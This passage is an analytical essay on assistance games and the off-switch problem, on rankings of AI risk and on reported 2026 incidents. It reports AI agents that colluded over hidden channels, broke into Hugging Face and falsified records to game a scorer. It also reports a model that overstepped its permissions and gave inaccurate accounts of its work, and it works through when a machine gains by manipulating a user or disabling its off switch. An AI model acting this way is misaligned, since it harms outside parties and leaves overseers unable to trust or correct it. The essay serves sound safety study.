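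To block this, designers have to add a rule about which preferences count or which changes earn credit. If they score the lease by the preferences she had *before* the encouragement, changing her and then signing is worth −2 − 1 = −3, because her yes no longer reveals anything about those preferences. Asking her first is then the best option again. They could instead penalize the assistant for changing her. In this example the penalty would have to be more than 3. If the stakes were ten times as high and the encouragement still subtracted 1, it would have to be more than 39, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every decision. A path-specific objective, which gives no credit for gains from such changes, would need no penalty.

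All of these additions require a judgement about which changes are acceptable, and uncertainty about her preferences doesn't supply one. The assistant also has to distinguish changing her from giving her information, such as what the rent would be.

### When people make mistakes

People sometimes make the wrong decision about whether to stop a machine. Suppose our viewer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she wants the bakery. Asking her is then worth

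6 − 14e

so the assistant should still ask unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. A very uncertain machine can therefore put up with a lot of human error. But if the assistant is 99% sure that she wants the bakery, signing at once is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. It should stop asking if she is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes override people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The danger is that an overconfident machine would treat competent adults the same way.

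Designers can't solve this by keeping the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the machine stops needing to ask

A machine might also learn enough from other sources to stop deferring. Suppose the assistant could disable its off switch and read our viewer's diary to find out for certain whether she wants the bakery. After a penalty of 1, doing this is worth 5, so the assistant should still ask her if she never makes mistakes. But if she is wrong 10% of the time, asking is worth only 4.6 and reading the diary is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their result assumes that the person's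 decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants.

If the assistant's beliefs are accurate, it does no harm, since it will sign the lease only if she wants it. An assistant that knew all her preferences would also take into account any objection she might have to its reading her diary. But people need an off switch most when a machine is mistaken, and a confident machine has the same reason to disable the switch whether it is right or wrong.

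If the assistant starts by giving zero probability to something she wants, nothing she does can raise that probability, so the assistant can become confident and wrong. It can also misinterpret her behaviour. If it assumes she answers questions about the bakery by tossing a coin, it will expect −1 from asking and switch itself off instead, even if she is perfectly reliable. The machine therefore has to be suitably uncertain about how her behaviour reflects her preferences, as well as about the preferences themselves.

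### When people disagree

A bakery lease might suit our viewer but ruin the sister who lends her the money, and they would then disagree about whether to stop the assistant. The off-switch game has only one person in it, so it can't be used to work out which sister should decide.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that act for several people. It points out that impossibility results from voting theory apply, and that people may mislead the robot to get their way. Suppose an assistant chooses a holiday for the two sisters by adding up its value to each of them. Our viewer values the sea at 6 and the mountains at 4, while her sister values them at 3 and 7. The assistant chooses the mountains, by 11 to 9. If our viewer pretended that the mountains were worth nothing to her, it would choose the sea, by 9 to 7, and she would get a holiday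 worth 2 more to her.

Such pretence requires sacrifices when the assistant learns from behaviour. To convince it, she might have to turn down a free weekend in the mountains, and if the weekend is worth more than 2 to her, the lie isn't worthwhile. Fickinger and colleagues investigate how far such sacrifices discourage people from misleading a robot. Even if everyone were honest, designers would have to decide how to compare different people's preferences and how much weight to give cruel ones. Russell lists both as open questions.

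### Helping people build houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for small problems with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. The person has a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed were wrong. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, instead learns to predict the blueprint and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to plan.

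The assistant cut the number of blocks a simulated person had to place or break from about 245 to 179. Real people rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. After it had built some walls too high, a person removed one of the extra blocks and the assistant removed the rest.

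The experiment also shows how much depends on the model of human behaviour. Working alone, real people completed 42% of a house in five minutes. Two models that assumed people pursue their goals almost perfectly completed 96% and 97%, while one that only imitated recorded players completed 17%. A model that combined planning and imitation completed 44%, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant. They could choose it because they had given people blueprints and could watch them build. It would be much harder to check a model of how someone's behaviour reveals whether she wants to change careers.

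### Tests with language models

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to conversations in which people's goals develop. For example, a shopper asks for cake ingredients, then says that the cake is for 12 people and must contain no dairy. In the paper's system, GOOD, a language model suggests goals the user might have, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. The researchers tested it on shopping, household tasks and coding. In each area, at least one version matched or outperformed assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it. However, language models played the users and did most of the scoring.

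A smaller test with 30 multiple-choice questions illustrates the danger of leaving the right goal out of the candidates. When the right goal was included, GOOD's method of comparing candidates in pairs always found it, while asking a model directly for the most likely goal worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, the pairwise method was right only a third of the time, about the same as the alternatives.

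Ma and colleagues' framework could also give an assistant an incentive to change what people want. It rewards the assistant for how many of the user's current goals it satisfies, so the assistant could score better by persuading a shopper to want more things that are easy to find. The researchers did not train GOOD to maximise this reward, so their experiments don't show whether an assistant would learn to influence users in this way.

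*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same reasoning as the off-switch game to decide when a language model should ask a question. Its method, REVOIR, estimates how much an answer would improve the model's next action, and has the model ask only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In the bakery example, the answer is worth 6, so the assistant would ask if the burden were less than 6.

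The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. With some example users to learn from, it satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it relied less on questions when users could correct its answers afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when set to reason for longer, apparently because they used the extra effort to work on their answers.

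These results suggest that keeping track of uncertainty can make language models more helpful. But they are only indirect evidence about safety, because the users were simulated and the models had no incentive to resist correction.

Finding the best strategy in an assistance game is also difficult. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step, but says planning for the general case is still too slow to use while a robot is working. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version of the game and shows that efficient algorithms can approach about 63% of the reward from the best pair of strategies, and that none can guarantee more unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Approximate solutions may be good enough in practice, but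 the off-switch theorem assumes that the robot correctly works out which option is best.

### How close is current chatbot training?

Training a chatbot on human ratings partly follows Russell's third principle, because the chatbot learns about people's preferences from the replies they choose. It follows the second much less, because it treats the reward model's score as if it were the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rewarding single replies discourages a chatbot from asking what the user meant, and that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful replies. In an assistance game, fooling the person does not by itself increase the reward, because the reward depends on what she wants, not on whether she approves.

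Carroll and colleagues compare this training to scoring by a person's final preferences, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. The assistant did best under that scoring rule by talking our viewer into the bakery.

A chatbot trained this way may still ask questions and accept corrections if raters like it to. But its deference would be a habit that training on different ratings could remove. Ma and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add the reasoning of an assistance game to existing language models without training the models to play one.

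Laidlaw and colleagues outline how such training could work. One language model would play a user with a written task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that merely convinced the user it had succeeded would get no reward. Nor would it benefit from changing what the user wanted, because the written task would stay the same. But this is another way of scoring by initial preferences. If a real user changed her mind for a good reason mid-conversation, an assistant trained this way might keep working on what she had first wanted.

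## Is this the most serious long-run problem that AI poses?

If nobody gets assistance games to work outside small tests, capable systems may pursue objectives that leave out much of what people care about. Some people who accept Russell's argument go further and claim that this is the worst long-run danger of AI. But someone could agree that such systems would be very dangerous and still be more afraid of a dictator with perfectly obedient ones.

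### What would put it first

A problem could be the most serious because it would do the most harm, because the harm would be irreversible, because it is the most likely to happen, or because too few people are working on it. The argument that giving machines the wrong objective is the most serious problem relies mostly on the first two reasons.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes *loss of control* as a situation in which regaining control of AI systems would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds on this distinction. If regaining control were extremely costly, people could still eventually recover, but if it were impossible, the loss would be permanent. A permanent loss wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, and might instead leave people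 alive with no say in what happened to them.

Severity can make up for a low probability. A 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million, the same as eight disasters certain to kill a million each. But this result depends on the probability, which is hard to estimate because there are no past cases to base it on. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll is only 8,000.

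Neglect helps show where more effort would be useful, not how bad a danger is. It may even count against putting wrong objectives first. Companies have a commercial reason to work on wrong objectives, since few customers will pay for a system that ignores their instructions. They have much less reason to stop themselves from becoming too powerful.

### What researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its fourth survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the average answer as 18.3% and the median as 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023.

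Only about 10% of the researchers the survey contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the risk.

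The sample could also be biased the other way. AI Impacts thinks it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, some of whom have publicly given high figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One can't average these figures, because their time frames and conditions differ.

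Forecasters in a tournament on existential risk were much less worried, and put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, according to Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers' answers in one large survey ranged from 0% to 100%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question, but warns that their answers probably reflect published surveys.

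The wording of a question can also change the answer a lot. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every *occupation*. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. Since rewording the question moved the answer by 56 years, the difference between a risk of 10% and one of 18% doesn't mean much.

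The survey's question also covers every way AI could cause extinction, including a war that people start with it, so the answers can't show whether wrong objectives are the worst danger. Saeri and colleagues addressed this more directly by asking experts to compare 24 risks. In late 2025, 272 experts anonymously estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They then read one another's reasons and could revise their estimates.

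| Risk | If companies and governments carry on as they are | If they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Wrong objectives don't come first in either column, but the gaps are small and the estimates imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The categories also overlap, because "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from systems with the wrong goals. When each expert could name three top concerns, no risk appeared on more than 26.8% of the lists.

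Five years is too short to test a claim about the long run, and the study's threshold doesn't distinguish a million deaths from the end of humanity. Suppose that half of the catastrophes from wrong objectives would be permanent, but only one in 20 of those from weapons. Based on the second column, the chance of a *permanent* catastrophe would then be 4.5% from wrong objectives and 0.6% from weapons. I made up those shares for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the ranking depends on them.

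### Obedient machines

A machine that did exactly what its user wanted would solve the problem of wrong objectives, but the user might want to kill people. There is already more direct evidence for the danger of misuse than for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say that criminals and groups with links to governments are using AI tools in cyberattacks. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

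Many researchers consider such uses the greater threat. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. The poll is too small to be strong evidence. Misuse also seems less likely to do permanent harm, since people have recovered from terrible wars and epidemics, although an engineered disease could be worse than any of them.

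Concentration of power comes closer to being as serious a problem. According to an analysis cited by Saeri and colleagues, power is spread out partly because economies and governments need people's work, thought and consent. Strikes succeed because they stop factories, and coups can fail because soldiers refuse to shoot. A ruler whose machines could run the factories and do the shooting would have much less to fear from strikers or disobedient soldiers. Such rule might last indefinitely, and perfectly obedient machines would make it more secure.

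Research that only makes machines follow instructions could therefore reduce the danger of wrong objectives while increasing another. The second danger also doesn't depend on the disputed claim that trained systems will acquire goals of their own and protect them. For both reasons, I don't think the arguments show that wrong objectives are clearly the more serious problem.

People could also lose influence without anyone taking it from them. Bengio and colleagues call this *passive* loss of control and distinguish it from the *active* kind, in which a system undermines human control. Suppose a town uses AI to draft its annual budget. The drafts are good, so the council changes them less each year, and after 20 years no councillor can tell a good budget from a bad one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. *The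 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people might also give up control on purpose by releasing systems that act very independently.

The town has a problem even if the budgets are perfect, because if residents want something different, no one knows how to change the budgets any longer. A wrong objective would make the problem worse. If the system had been cutting costs by letting the drains decay, the councillors would be unlikely to notice. When the two dangers combine in this way, ranking them separately makes little sense.

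### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of what the ranking assumes. They argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. In their view, it changes the world as organisations learn to use it, which takes decades and leaves time to find faults. They think a company is unlikely to put a system in charge of anything important before it has proved reliable at less important work. They also argue that people can limit what a system can do, for instance by restricting its access and monitoring it, without first giving it the right values.

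Part of this fits well with the *International AI Safety Report*, to which both of them contributed. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a system that can undermine control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. People decide where to deploy it. A system that drafts budgets but can't send them to the bank has fewer ways to do harm than one that can.

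Much of the disagreement is about whether companies will be this careful. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition may push companies to loosen restrictions that are expensive or slow them down. Restrictions can also fail, as some of OpenAI's did in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

AI systems had been exploiting badly designed tests for some time. In *reward hacking*, a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing what the designers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing people that it was right, without making its answers more accurate. They also report that penalising reward hacking can teach a system to hide it.

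In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the one method the rules allow. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

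OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scoring worked rather than stealing answers. The agents already had a way to work out the answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also read a record of their work and fail any agent that had broken the rules.

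As the investigators understand it, OpenAI didn't check the records, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores just by handing in their answers. Instead, hundreds of them broke into another company's systems to learn how to get past the check they expected.

This is strong evidence that a system can pursue a score even when doing so conflicts with what people meant. The instructions stated the rule clearly, and the agents discussed it at length. According to the investigators, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. They seem to have understood what people wanted, as Steven Pinker would expect of intelligent machines, but still acted against it.

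But the agents didn't behave quite like the machines in the theoretical arguments, each of which maximises its own score. Some ran experiments because the results would help the other agents, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. This may be because OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. If so, a useful habit from training had carried over into a situation where it did harm, and the behaviour can be explained without assuming that the agents had a fixed goal.

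The incident also made part of a February assessment out of date. Bengio and colleagues had written that agents couldn't yet operate on their own for as long as loss of control would require. In July, many of OpenAI's agents ran for several days, and together they achieved things that the investigators think none could have achieved alone. But they still depended on OpenAI's computers, and most of those involved in the attack stopped running on 12 July, apparently because something outside their control shut them down.

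The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot".

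### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

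Mint's account suggests why this is hard to fix. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when its first approach fails, but the same tendency can lead it to try things that nobody has allowed.

The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it went ahead even when its reasoning included the fact that an action was outside the permitted scope, because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off for these tests, and the model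 may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

We would expect a rise from one model to the next if greater capability makes a wrong objective more dangerous, but the rise is weak evidence for a general rule because the models differ in other ways. The newer model may also have succeeded more often without trying more often. OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before release and held the model back, so people could still correct this mistake.

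### How far the comparison with feeds goes

The agents' score was a proxy for skill at hacking, much as a click is a proxy for what a viewer values. In both kinds of system, a single flaw in the measure affects thousands of agents or millions of users at once.

In both cases, the fault can be hard to correct. Turning off X's algorithm for seven weeks didn't reverse the opinions that users seem to have acquired from it. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another messages before the attack. On 6 July the company replaced the software they were using and wiped the messages, but it didn't change what had led the agents to look for a way to communicate, and two days later new agents had found another one.

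Changing a feed's objective is much easier than changing an agent's behaviour. A feed like X's applies its weights each time it ranks posts, so a new weight takes effect as soon as engineers install it. An agent's score shapes its behaviour mainly during training. Afterwards, the effects are spread through an enormous network, and engineers can't make the agent respect limits by editing a single number. They have to retrain it or restrict what it can do. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning share some of this difficulty.

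No feed is known to have resisted correction either. A feed can only choose and order posts, so it can't stop an engineer from editing its formula. Agents that can write and run code have many more options, and OpenAI's agents worked hard to falsify the records of what they had done. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but records that fool a scorer could mislead an engineer too. Feeds therefore provide evidence that a proxy can go wrong on a large scale. The long-run danger is so severe, however, because a machine might also prevent people from fixing the proxy, and feeds provide no evidence about whether one would.

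In some ways, feeds are a better example of gradual loss of influence. People opened an app because it was convenient, and most left the default setting alone, without any company seizing control of what they read.

### The machine's objective or the company's?

To tell whether a fault lies with the machine or the company, we can imagine a feed that did exactly what its company wanted. It would still hold people's attention, because the company earns money from it. The main fault then lies with the company's aims. An expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues compared AI with social media for this reason, arguing that people are responsible for the misinformation they share but platforms should "bear the brunt" of our concern.

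A perfectly obedient agent, by contrast, would have told OpenAI that its ExploitGym task was impossible. OpenAI gained nothing from the cheating, since a faked score is poor evidence of how well a model can hack, and the company also had to deal with the attack. Here the training had produced behaviour that the company didn't want. The flattering version of GPT-4o falls somewhere in between, because the users who tried it liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

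OpenAI still made choices that contributed to the attack. It gave many of its agents tasks they couldn't complete, and ran tens of thousands of agents at once. It restarted the tests on 7 July, days after it began investigating a security problem that its agents had caused. Saeri and colleagues write that companies may take such risks because a developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the burden, while everyone benefits. This pressure exists even if every company wants safe machines.

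Which remedies could work depends on the cause of the problem. If a law gave X a strong enough reason to care whether its users were satisfied, X's engineers could start changing the weights immediately, even if finding good ones took longer. OpenAI already had a reason to stop its agents from breaking the rules and had instructed them not to, yet in September another agent got around restrictions on internet access. The company then halted training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.
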